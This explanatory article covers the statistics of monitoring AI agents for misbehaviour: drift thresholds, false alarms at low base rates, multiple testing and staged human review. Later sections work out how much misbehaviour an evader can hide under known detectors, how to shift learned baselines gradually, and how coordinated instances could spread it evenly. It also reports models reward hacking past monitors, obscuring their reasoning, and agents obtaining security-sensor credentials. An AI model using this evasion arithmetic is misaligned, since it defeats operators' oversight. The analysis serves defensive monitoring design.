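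Operators can make tests harder for agents to recognise by writing new versions of the tasks or mixing replays of old customer requests into ordinary work. New versions may differ in difficulty from the old ones, so an older model should take them too. Operators can also compare the test results with telemetry from real use. If real behaviour changes within each kind of task but test results do not, the agents may be recognising the tests, or the tests may miss what has changed.

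### A threshold that flagged nearly everyone

Narayanan and Nagaraj's framework represents agents as a graph of who depends on whom, so that when one agent fails its checks, the operator can block those that rely on its output. To detect drift, it converts each reasoning record into a list of numbers, then compares the average of the latest 100 lists with a frozen baseline average of up to 500. The drift measure is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.

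In a simulation of 17 agents, the researchers injected drift into seven. All seven scored 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds, while the ten normal agents scored about 0.6 to 0.9 times theirs. The simulation used no language model. Its reasoning records were random vectors and the injected drift was large, so the clean separation is weak evidence of how well the method would work on real agents.

The researchers also tried a common way of choosing the threshold, which is to split the baseline in half, measure the distance between the halves and repeat. With this threshold, about 90% of the normal agents with the largest baselines would have triggered an alarm, instead of the intended 5%.

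The reason is sample size. When nothing has changed, the typical distance between two averages is proportional to the sum of one over each sample size:

- Two halves of the baseline: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
- Real monitoring: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

The typical distance in real monitoring is therefore 1.5 times the typical distance between two halves. The distance combines 128 numbers, so it varies little by chance, and a threshold for the top 5% is only about 20% above the typical two-halves value. Nearly every normal reading exceeds that threshold. For agents with only 50 baseline records, the error is in the opposite direction (0.08 instead of 0.03), and one drifted agent received only a mild warning.

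The researchers set the threshold by imitating the real comparison exactly. They draw 500 records and then 100 from the baseline at random, with replacement, and measure the distance between the two samples. They repeat this 1,000 times and choose the value that only 5% of the distances exceed. Readings between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold lead to human review, and higher ones to suspension.

This still assumes that normal records are independent and resemble the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that real records may depend on recent ones or change slowly for innocent reasons, which would make the threshold too low. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids part of this problem by calibrating on whole dialogues without drift. Its detectors, including CUSUM, use a moving average of 20 values, so consecutive averages share 19 values and Siegmund's formula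 would not apply.

### Few measurements of deployed agents

Most published results about drift in agents come from simulations or short tests. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but its 847 workflows were simulated. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents exceed their permissions during multi-step tasks. Tasks that led an agent to do this at least once did so in about 83–86% of repeated attempts. Copies of an agent given the same task may therefore go wrong together, but the result doesn't show whether they go wrong more often over months.

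There is little evidence from deployed systems. One dataset in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) consists of a single author's conversations with AI assistants. According to Kaplan's review, Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test, but two measurements can't show whether this was a trend or a single change. None of the studies of deployed models in that review states how small a change it could have detected.

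The goblins and the Claude Code complaints are better documented, though neither was misbehaviour in the sense of an agent acting against its operator. Anyone counting goblins would have easily detected the increase. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before GPT-5.1, a daily sample of 100,000 answers would have contained about 10 such answers, and about 27 after the 175% rise. That is an increase of more than five standard deviations in a single day's count, but nobody had a reason to chart the word in advance. A provider that keeps samples of old answers can still count the word in them once someone becomes suspicious.

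## How many false alarms follow when misbehaviour is rare?

Suppose a provider runs a million agent sessions a day, and 10 of them involve misbehaviour. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 sessions, which is about 10,000. Its precision is therefore 9 in about 10,009, or 0.09%. A reviewer going through the flagged sessions in random order would read about 1,000 of them, on average, before finding a real case.

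Bayes' rule gives the precision for any base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F:

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

In terms of odds, the rule is that a flag multiplies the odds that a session is bad by R/F, here 0.9/0.01 = 90. That is strong evidence, but the odds were 1 to 99,999 before the flag, so they are still only about 1 to 1,100 after it.

For half of the flags to be correct, recall divided by the false positive rate (R/F) has to be 99,999. With 90% recall, this means a false positive rate of about 1 in 110,000. Catching all 10 bad sessions would raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 0.9%.

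Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The detector classifies 99% of sessions correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% correctly.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins. A later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each affect 10 records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are true. If recall drops to 70%, the figure is still 58%. But at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect recall.

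When Axelsson compared published results with this standard, several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few nearly met it, though he doubted their results would hold in ordinary use.

He also expected people to stop responding to alarms long before most of them were false. His evidence came from the control rooms of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. The requirement that half of all alarms be true is therefore only a rule of thumb. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that the acceptable precision depends on how burdensome an intervention is and what harm it prevents. Phoning customers before large bank transfers can be worthwhile even if most of the calls are unnecessary.

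### Tests that contain too many attacks

Most tests of agent detectors contain a far higher share of misbehaviour than a provider would see. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None varied that share.

The researchers tested several detectors on recorded sessions, some of which an attacker had hijacked with instructions hidden in a tool's output. One detector was a simple statistical model of which tools an agent called and how it behaved. Its AUC was 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about 15 of the 203 alerts it raised per 1,000 sessions would be real. If 0.1% were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

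Precision also depended on which innocent sessions the test included. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary innocent sessions but 39% of those the benchmark included as hard cases. At a 2% base rate, precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary sessions and 3.9% with only hard ones. The false positive rate of a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 varied even more, from 3.8% in one benchmark to 31.3% in another, which would give precisions of 32% and 5% respectively. A provider therefore has to measure the false positive rate on its own traffic.

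*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) has the same problem with ordinary failures. Agents failed in 87% of its test runs, and precision was 97–99%. The paper calculates that one detector's precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

Even a detector with no false alarms in a test may produce thousands in use. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 innocent sessions. If a detector raises no false alarms in n innocent sessions, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 825 sessions, that upper limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 false alarms per million innocent sessions. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 110,000 would take about 330,000 innocent sessions with no false alarms. This detector had also learned to recognise how the benchmark's data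 had been generated, and it did no better than chance on a second benchmark.

Innocent sessions are easy to collect even when misbehaviour is rare. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* sets its alarm threshold from scores on harmless records alone, so the false positive rate doesn't depend on how common misuse is. But a low rate is only possible if the scores are fine-grained enough. If a judge gives its highest score to one innocent session in 1,000, no threshold that flags anything can have a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000.

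Very low false positive rates seem possible for single actions. Anthropic's internal monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, so even if every block was a mistake, its false positive rate was only about that high. But the risk of a mistake grows with the number of actions in a session, and up to about 0.4% of innocent sessions with 200 actions could contain a wrongly blocked action. The block rate also doesn't show how much misbehaviour the monitor missed.

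### What grouping changes

Suppose the provider sorts the day's million sessions into 1,000 groups of 1,000 and tests each group as a whole. If all 10 bad sessions fall in one group and the false positive rate is 0.1% per group, the provider can expect about one false alarm a day and at most one correct alarm. About half of the alarms could then be correct. To reach the same share by testing sessions one at a time, the provider would need a false positive rate less than one hundredth as high.

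However, reviewers have to open 1,000 sessions for each alarm. They may have to read 2,000 to find the 10 bad ones, so 0.5% of the sessions they read contain misbehaviour, five to six times the 0.09% from flagging sessions one by one.

The group test also has to detect 10 bad sessions among 1,000. Suppose it counts the flags from the original detector. A group with no bad sessions gets about 10 flags, give or take 3, while a group with 10 bad sessions gets about 19. To keep the false positive rate per group below 0.1%, the provider has to set the limit at 22 flags, which the group with bad sessions reaches only about one time in five.

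Smaller groups work much better, as long as the bad sessions still fall in the same group. With 10,000 groups of 100, a group with no bad sessions gets one flag on average, and a limit of 7 flags produces fewer than one false alarm a day across all the groups. A group that contains all 10 bad sessions reaches the limit more than 99% of the time, and reviewers have only 100 sessions to open. It therefore makes sense to group sessions by something one culprit's sessions are likely to share, such as an account or a target.

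If the 10 sessions are spread across 10 groups of 1,000, each group gets only 0.9 extra flags, too few to distinguish from chance. Even a test that perfectly identified those 10 groups would leave 10,000 sessions to read, as many as the original detector flagged.

These figures assume that innocent flags are independent, but a security company might get 30 every day because its agents legitimately look for weaknesses in software. The provider can compare such a customer's flags with the same customer's past records, as long as those records are free of misbehaviour. Grouping by content has a similar difficulty, and the cross-account monitor tested in May 2026 still flagged at least 1.47% of benign conversations.

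### Many tests at once

A provider that calculates 20 metrics for each of 1,000 groups every hour runs 480,000 tests a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per test, it will get 480 false alarms a day even if no agent misbehaves.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day of 480,000 tests below 5%, each test must have a false positive rate of 0.05/480,000, or about 1 in 10 million. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

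The correction makes real changes much harder to detect. For normally distributed metrics, it raises the alarm limit from 3.1 to 5.2 standard deviations, which cuts the chance of detecting a shift of 4 standard deviations from about 82% to about 12%. Holm's correction, which Abbasi and colleagues used when comparing detectors, is slightly less strict. It divides the significance level by the number of tests for the smallest p-value, by one fewer for the next smallest, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. With 480,000 tests and only a few real effects, the difference is negligible.

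A team that expects to investigate several alarms may not mind if one of them is false. In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q,

where q is the acceptable share. It then raises an alarm for the i smallest p-values.

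Suppose 1,000 groups each have one p-value, q is 10%, and the smallest p-values are as follows:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00028 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.0004 | No |
| 5 | 0.00210 | 0.0005 | No |

If all later p-values also exceed their limits, the procedure raises three alarms. Bonferroni at 10% would use the first limit for every group and raise only one.

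The gain from controlling the false discovery rate mostly disappears when misbehaviour is very rare. If 18 of the million sessions are flagged at q = 50%, and 9 of them are bad, the limit for the 18th p-value is 18 × 0.5/1,000,000, or about 1 in 110,000. This is the same false positive rate that Bayes' rule required.

### When tests are not independent

Dependence between tests doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it can make them arrive together. A thousand independent tests, each run daily with a false positive rate of 0.1%, produce about one false alarm a day, and rarely more than five. Suppose instead that many groups use the same search tool, and one day in 200 an update to the tool pushes 200 groups over the limit. The average is still one false alarm a day, but the team will go months without any and then get 200 at once.

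*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) gives a milder example from a detector for agents that are about to leak information. At a nominal flag rate of 5% per call, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one flag if flags were independent. The actual figure was 59%, because flags clustered in some episodes. A provider that stops a session at the first flag therefore can't predict how many sessions it will stop from the per-call rate alone.

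Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other, but the correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. If tokens read, tokens written and running time always rise together, testing all three is closer to running one test than three. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. For m tests, a version that holds under any dependence divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 tests.

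The operator can often avoid these formulas by replaying records of normal days. For each day, it runs all 480,000 tests and records the smallest p-value. It then sets the limit so that the smallest p-value fell below it on only one day in 20. The replay preserves the dependence between metrics, groups and hours, but estimating the limit well requires at least a few months of records.

Another option is to wait for a second alarm from the same test an hour later. If false alarms in the two hours were independent, the false positive rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. But innocent causes, such as a product launch, often last longer than an hour, so the improvement would be smaller. The delay also gives a fast attack more time.

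### From cheap statistics to human review

If reviewers spend 10 minutes on each of the 10,009 sessions that the original detector flagged, they need about 1,670 hours a day, which is the work of more than 200 people. Providers therefore run fast checks first, then use slower, more careful checks on the sessions those flag.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a design of this kind for companies that run agents on Google's service. Statistical and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer evaluates the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation, and a third examines individual tool calls. The system works from logs, so it doesn't slow the agents down, but it can't stop an action before it happens. The overview gives no error rates or alert volumes, so it is not evidence that the system works.

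The next table follows the million sessions through such a sequence, with error rates chosen for illustration.

| Check | Recall | False positive rate | Bad sessions left | Innocent sessions left | Share that are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Statistics | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Language model | 80% | 1% | 7.2 | 100 | 6.7% |
| Person | 90% | 5% | 6.5 | 5 | 56% |

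People now read about 107 sessions a day, which takes 18 hours at 10 minutes each, but recall falls to 65% because each check misses some of the real cases that reach it.

The table uses the same false positive rate for the model on flagged sessions as on all others. This is optimistic, because a legitimate security test may trigger both the statistic and the model. If the model wrongly sends 10% of the innocent sessions it reads to people, they have about 1,000 sessions to review, which takes 168 hours.

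The assumption about human judgement may be the weakest. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave auditors up to 90 minutes of active work to decide whether someone had sabotaged a research project. The auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 honest ones. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged and the error rates stayed the same, only 1.6% of flags would be correct. The researchers present this as an illustration rather than a forecast, since auditors who knew sabotage was rare might judge differently. If reviewing each of the 107 sessions also took 90 minutes, the provider would need 20 full-time reviewers.

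A provider with fewer people can set the threshold to fit the time they have for review, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends. Anthropic's offline system, for example, sends human reviewers only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts it flags. At 90 minutes each, those 50 or so transcripts a week would keep two people busy. But an outsider can't calculate the system's precision without knowing how many of them showed real misbehaviour. If a team always reads the 50 highest-scoring transcripts, its workload stays the same when misbehaviour increases, so the provider should also count how many transcripts exceed a fixed score.

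A first check is only useful if the share of bad sessions is substantially higher among those it flags. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. Doubling the share helps to find common faults, such as repeatedly promising work that the model cannot do. If a fault occurs in only 10 sessions in a million, doubling would raise the share to about 20 in a million. The statistical check in the table raises it 90-fold.

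Users can review some of the alarms themselves. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session for the user to examine, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A user who set the task can often judge this faster than a stranger. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. User review gives no protection if the user is misusing the agent.

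### Unknown base rates and scarce labels

A real provider wouldn't know that 10 sessions in a million are bad. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. For a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the range is wide:

| Base rate | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
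| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

In principle, the provider can estimate the base rate from the share of sessions that the detector flags:

π = (share flagged − F) / (R − F).

But this requires knowing F very precisely. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimate of F changes the estimated number of bad sessions by about 110 in a million, more than ten times the true number.

Reading sessions at random avoids the detector's errors but takes too long. A random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including any of the 10 bad sessions. If reviewers find no bad sessions in the sample, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3,000 of the million are bad. Counting the flagged sessions that reviewers confirm as bad gives a minimum for the total, but the provider also needs to know the detector's recall to estimate the total.

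Reviewers may disagree about whether a flagged session is misbehaviour. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour, people rated the cases on a scale from 0 to 5. Their agreement was 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If one reviewer labels 7 of 107 flagged sessions as misbehaviour and another labels 14, the detector's precision is 6.5% by the first reviewer's labels and 13% by the second's.

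Providers can create labelled cases by planting misbehaviour in test sessions. If a detector catches 45 of 50 planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. The provider can't estimate the base rate from planted cases, because it chose how many to plant. Sheahan's test set contained a higher share of problem cases than real traffic does, so we can't tell from its results how many false alarms the same judges would raise in everyday use.

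## How much misbehaviour can escape a detector that is known?

Planted cases show how well a detector catches misbehaviour that isn't designed to evade it. A user or agent that knows which statistics a provider computes, and what values raise an alarm, can try to keep those statistics below the alarm level. Probability theory puts a limit on how much misbehaviour can escape detection this way.

### The ceiling on any detector

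Suppose an agent ends each session by uploading a report. An evader adds stolen data to some of the reports, which changes the distribution of upload sizes:

| Upload | Normal sessions | Altered sessions | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 70% | 64% | −6 |
| Medium | 25% | 28% | +3 |
| Large | 5% | 8% | +3 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each outcome, which here is (6 + 3 + 3)/2 = 6 percentage points, or 0.06. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

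A detector that flags large uploads has a recall of 8% and a false positive rate of 5%, a difference of 3 points. One that flags medium and large uploads has 36% and 30%, a difference of 6. The difference is always the sum of the last column over the rows that the detector flags, so nothing beats flagging exactly those outcomes that have become more common. Therefore:

recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

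*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) states the same fact in terms of errors, showing that the best possible test's false alarm and miss rates add up to one minus the distance. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on detectors of AI-written text, explains that the overlap between two distributions is a property of what the detector observes. A better algorithm can approach the limit that this overlap sets on detection, but it can't raise that limit.

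Guaranteeing a low false positive rate for every individual can further reduce the maximum share of misbehaviour a detector can catch. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) considers a university that wants a false positive rate below 1% for every student. If one student's writing is within a distance of 0.05 of AI-generated text, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-generated essays. Similarly, if a provider promises every customer a low false positive rate, its recall is limited by the customer whose normal work looks most like misbehaviour, perhaps a security company whose agents legitimately probe networks.

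More data raises the limit on how well any detector can perform. If an action shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, the total variation distance for that action is 0.02. For 10,000 independent actions with the same shift, it is 0.99. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that, for a fixed difference between two sources, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate. To stay hidden, an evader must therefore make the difference per action smaller as the number of actions grows.

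### The square-root limit

How much smaller? Suppose the detector measures one feature of each action. Under normal behaviour the feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evader shifts the mean by d. The derivation has three steps:

1. Relative entropy is another measure of how different two distributions are: the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For one action, it is d²/2.
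2. The relative entropies of independent actions add up, so for n actions the total is nd²/2.
3. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy. Here that is √(nd²/4), or d√n/2.

To be sure of keeping the distance at or below 0.1, the evader must shift each of the n actions by at most 0.2/√n standard deviations. The total shift is then at most 0.2√n times the standard deviation of a single action.

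| Actions | Shift per action | Total shift | Extra insurance policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 200 | 80 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00002 | 2,000 | 800 |

The last column applies this to the insurance agents, who recommend the expensive policy in 20% of conversations. The standard deviation for one conversation is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4 recommendations. In a week with a million conversations, the agents could therefore add about 80 recommendations to the usual 200,000 without being detected, compared with the 20,000 added by the drift described earlier.

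Pinsker's inequality slightly overestimates the distance at these shifts. The exact distance is about 0.08, so the evader could increase the shifts by about 25% before it reached 0.1. Without that increase, the population's average moves by only a fifth of its standard error, and the best test with a false positive rate of 1% has a recall of about 1.7%. But if the evader keeps the shift at 0.002 per action as the population grows, the average moves by 2 standard errors over a million actions and by 20 over a hundred million.

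The same square root appears in the theory of covert communication. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley consider a sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob over a noisy radio channel while a warden, Willie, tries to tell whether she is transmitting. In n uses of the channel, Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √n while Willie does little better than guessing. If she sends more than that as n grows, either Willie detects her or Bob can't reliably read the message. This result is only analogous to the earlier one, because Alice's signal adds power to the noise rather than shifting an average. Both hold because relative entropy grows with the square of a small change.

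Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* had found a similar law for steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary files. He imagined police searching a suspect's hard disk with a detector that gives too many false alarms to be trusted on any single picture. If the police pool the evidence from all the pictures, the amount the suspect can safely hide grows only as the square root of the number of pictures.

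### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that actions are independent, that normal behaviour is known exactly, that only one feature is measured, and that the detector pools all n actions. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how large the total shift can be while the average stays within a fifth of a standard error.

| Situation | 10,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions | Who benefits |
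| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All assumptions hold | 20 | 200 | |
| Actions correlate at 0.01 | 200 | 20,000 | Evader |
| The baseline comes from only 10,000 past actions | 28 | 2,000 | Evader |
| The detector starts afresh every 10,000 actions | 20 | 2,000 | Evader |
| 25 independent features all shift equally | 4 per feature | 40 per feature | Defender |

If actions are correlated or the baseline is uncertain, the total misbehaviour that can stay hidden eventually grows in proportion to n, because more data no longer reduces the noise. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) lists several results with the same exception in covert communication, where a sender can keep transmitting at a constant rate because the observer doesn't know exactly how noisy their channel normally is.

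*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies a better-informed warden, who first subtracts everything he can explain and knows the variance of what remains. The square-root law holds for this warden, and the amount that can be hidden depends on the noise he cannot remove. An operator can do something similar by adjusting for the task. If this halves the standard deviation of a feature, the hidden total also halves. Comparing with an unaffected control group of the same size would cancel noise common to both groups and cut the totals in the second row to about 28 and 280.

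Some kinds of dependence are less harmful. Bash and colleagues note that the law for steganography also holds for Markov data, in which each item depends only on the one before it.

Resource use data also often include a few enormous readings. Ker shows that averages then become reliable more slowly. In one such case, the total an evader can hide grows as n^(2/3), so a hundredfold increase in actions lets the evader hide 22 times as much, rather than 10 times. The defender can avoid this by counting how many readings exceed the usual median. But this count treats an enormous reading the same as a slightly high one, so it has to supplement the average rather than replace it.

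The evader's knowledge is also imperfect. According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, someone who could imitate normal data perfectly could hide an amount proportional to n, but in practice neither side knows the source that well. Agents may come closer than most hiders because they produce much of the normal data themselves. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that the square-root law for steganography can fail when the hider can write the cover data. For example, an agent that chooses the length of its reports controls part of the background that a detector would search for stolen data.

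Measuring more features helps only if the misbehaviour affects them. If it affects none of the measured features, the distance is zero and the theory places no limit on how much misbehaviour can escape detection.

The limit also applies to the measured shift, not the harm. Eighty unnecessary insurance policies do about eighty times the harm of one, so the hidden total is a sensible measure of harm in that case. The evader benefits when stealing a password, because it adds almost nothing to the size of an upload and does most of its damage the first time it leaves the company. If the harm can't be divided, as with shutting down a large training job, the defender has the advantage.

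### Why an even spread takes coordination

To add 80 recommendations a week, the 20,000 insurance agents would have to make one extra recommendation in every 12,500 conversations. Each agent handles 50 conversations a week, so 249 of every 250 agents would do nothing unusual in a given week.

An instance can't work out this rate from its own transcript, because the rate depends on how many instances are running and what the others do. In the drift described earlier, each instance made one extra recommendation a week, which moved the total by 50 standard deviations if the conversations are independent.

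The instances therefore need a common source for the rate. It could be a message, a shared file or a user's instructions, which leave traces that investigators can look for. It could also be a disposition that all copies acquired in training, which would let them follow the same rule without any contact. But a rule fixed in training might not suit the number of instances that the operator later runs. Bash and colleagues' scheme similarly requires Alice and Bob to share a codebook beforehand and keep it secret from Willie.

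Spreading the misbehaviour unevenly requires less agreement among instances. Ker shows that a test of the average responds only to the total amount hidden, however the hider divides it. But if a few instances carry the whole shift, they are more likely to be outliers, so the operator should also test for outliers.

### Baselines that learn from the evader

All of this assumes a fixed baseline. If the detector uses a growing or sliding baseline, an evader can shift it in steps too small to trigger the detector, until serious misbehaviour looks normal.

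Network security researchers studied this problem in the 2000s. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) found that an attack that grew gradually over several weeks could corrupt a detector that kept relearning what normal traffic looked like. Their 2009 paper, *Antidote*, presented a defence for that type of detector.

How easily an evader can move a detector's baseline depends on how much past data the detector keeps. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) cites a result by Nelson and Joseph that, for detectors that keep all past data, the number of false data points needed grows exponentially with the distance the baseline has to move.

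If a detector accepts a reading only when it lies within a distance ρ of the current average, reading number m can move the average by at most ρ/m. As the record grows from n readings to N, the average can therefore move by at most about ρ × ln(N/n). Moving it by 3ρ takes a record about 20 times as long as the original, and moving it by 5ρ takes one about 150 times as long. A detector that keeps only recent readings has less protection, because the original normal readings eventually drop out.

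A frozen reference removes the problem but goes out of date as ordinary behaviour drifts. The operator can also have people check a sample of new records before they enter the baseline, but this takes reviewers' time, and each small step may look acceptable.

### Secrecy, audits and independent records

The defender can also make the detector harder to know. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) measured how knowledge of the detector affects the amount that can be hidden in collections of 16 to 4,096 photographs. When the hider could consult the warden's own detector, the amount that stayed hidden grew roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of pictures. A hundred times as many pictures would conceal 40 times as much, compared with 10 times under the square-root law. Dworetzky and Fridrich attribute the faster growth to pictures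 whose scores hardly change when they contain a message.

When the hider's detector differed from the warden's, the hidden amount usually grew more slowly, even if the hider's detector was better. The researchers therefore advise the warden to keep her detector secret. But partial knowledge of it still helped the hider. When both sides used neural networks of different designs, the hidden amount still grew faster than the square root.

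When a detector is secret, outsiders can't check its false positive rate, and a wrongly flagged customer gets no useful explanation. Secrecy also weakens with use, since every blocked request reveals something about the detector. Red-teamers tested the cross-account monitor at the opposite extreme, where they could see its scores. An operator needs such tests in case the detector's details leak.

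Random deep audits work even if the evader knows about them. If reviewers closely examine a randomly chosen share a of all actions, and m actions are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is 1 − (1 − a)^m. The evader can't reduce this chance by staying close to the average.

An auditor who checks actions at random needs about 830 audits for a 50% chance of finding at least one of 8 bad actions among 10,000, and about 8,600 if there are 80 among a million. The population is 100 times as large but needs only about 10 times as many audits, because the evader's square-root limit also allows 10 times as many bad actions.

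The weakness of auditing is that reviewers have to recognise misbehaviour when they see it. They might notice stolen data in a report but miss the extra insurance recommendations. If they made errors at the same rates as the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage test, they would need about 1,500 audits instead of 830, and would wrongly flag more than 500 innocent actions.

Independent telemetry gives the evader more to keep consistent. A second, equally noisy measurement of the same feature only lowers the hidden total from 20 to 14. Telemetry is much more useful when it covers something the evader can't avoid affecting. An agent might describe an upload falsely in its transcript, but the stolen data still have to cross the network. The operator has to pay for storage, match the records to instances, and protect the systems that collect them. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for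 the company's security sensors in July 2026, so an operator can't assume this protection will hold.

### Training against the detector

An operator who finds misbehaviour will probably want to train it out of the model. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. If the operator reduces the reward whenever a detector flags an answer, honest work and unflagged misbehaviour both become more rewarding than flagged misbehaviour. Training can then increase either one, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

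Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model solved programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let it pass without a correct solution, and a monitor penalised suspected cheating. The monitors included a larger language model and a probe, a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activity. They ran each experiment ten times.

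Most runs with these monitors still ended in cheating, because the model learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work during training.

The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly changing some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate, because the model could find no pattern in the simulated monitors' mistakes. The researchers estimated that cheating under the 90% version earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

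This indirectly supports random audits, since a model can't learn which actions reviewers will select. But the researchers built these monitors from correct labels, which no operator has. And if the auditors have a predictable blind spot, random selection doesn't remove it.

A detector can also become less reliable while the training appears to succeed. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on earlier cheating in the same environment. The probe kept cheating low, but in new runs the model's internal activity still moved away from what the probe could detect. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports that runs differing only in random seed gave the same low monitor reading, although some contained little cheating and others almost nothing but cheating. An operator who sees alarms fall after such training can't tell from the alarms alone whether the misbehaviour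 has stopped.

These results agree with a 2025 study by Baker and others, cited by Wong and colleagues, in which penalising suspicious reasoning could fail to stop the cheating and lead the model to obscure its reasoning. All this evidence concerns monitors that judge single answers. A population statistic reveals less about what any one instance did, so a model might take longer to learn to satisfy it, but these experiments don't test that.

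Choosing between versions of a model can have a similar effect without any penalty during training. Suppose a provider trains ten versions, five of which misbehave, and its detector catches four of the five. If the provider releases one of the remaining six at random, the chance of a misbehaving release falls from one half to one sixth. But if the released version does misbehave, it is the one the detector missed, and the same detector will probably miss it again after release.

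The provider can keep a second detector out of both training and selection. It then has to avoid using that detector's findings to correct the model, or replace the detector each time it uses them. Rejecting a release because of the second detector's findings also makes that detector part of the selection.
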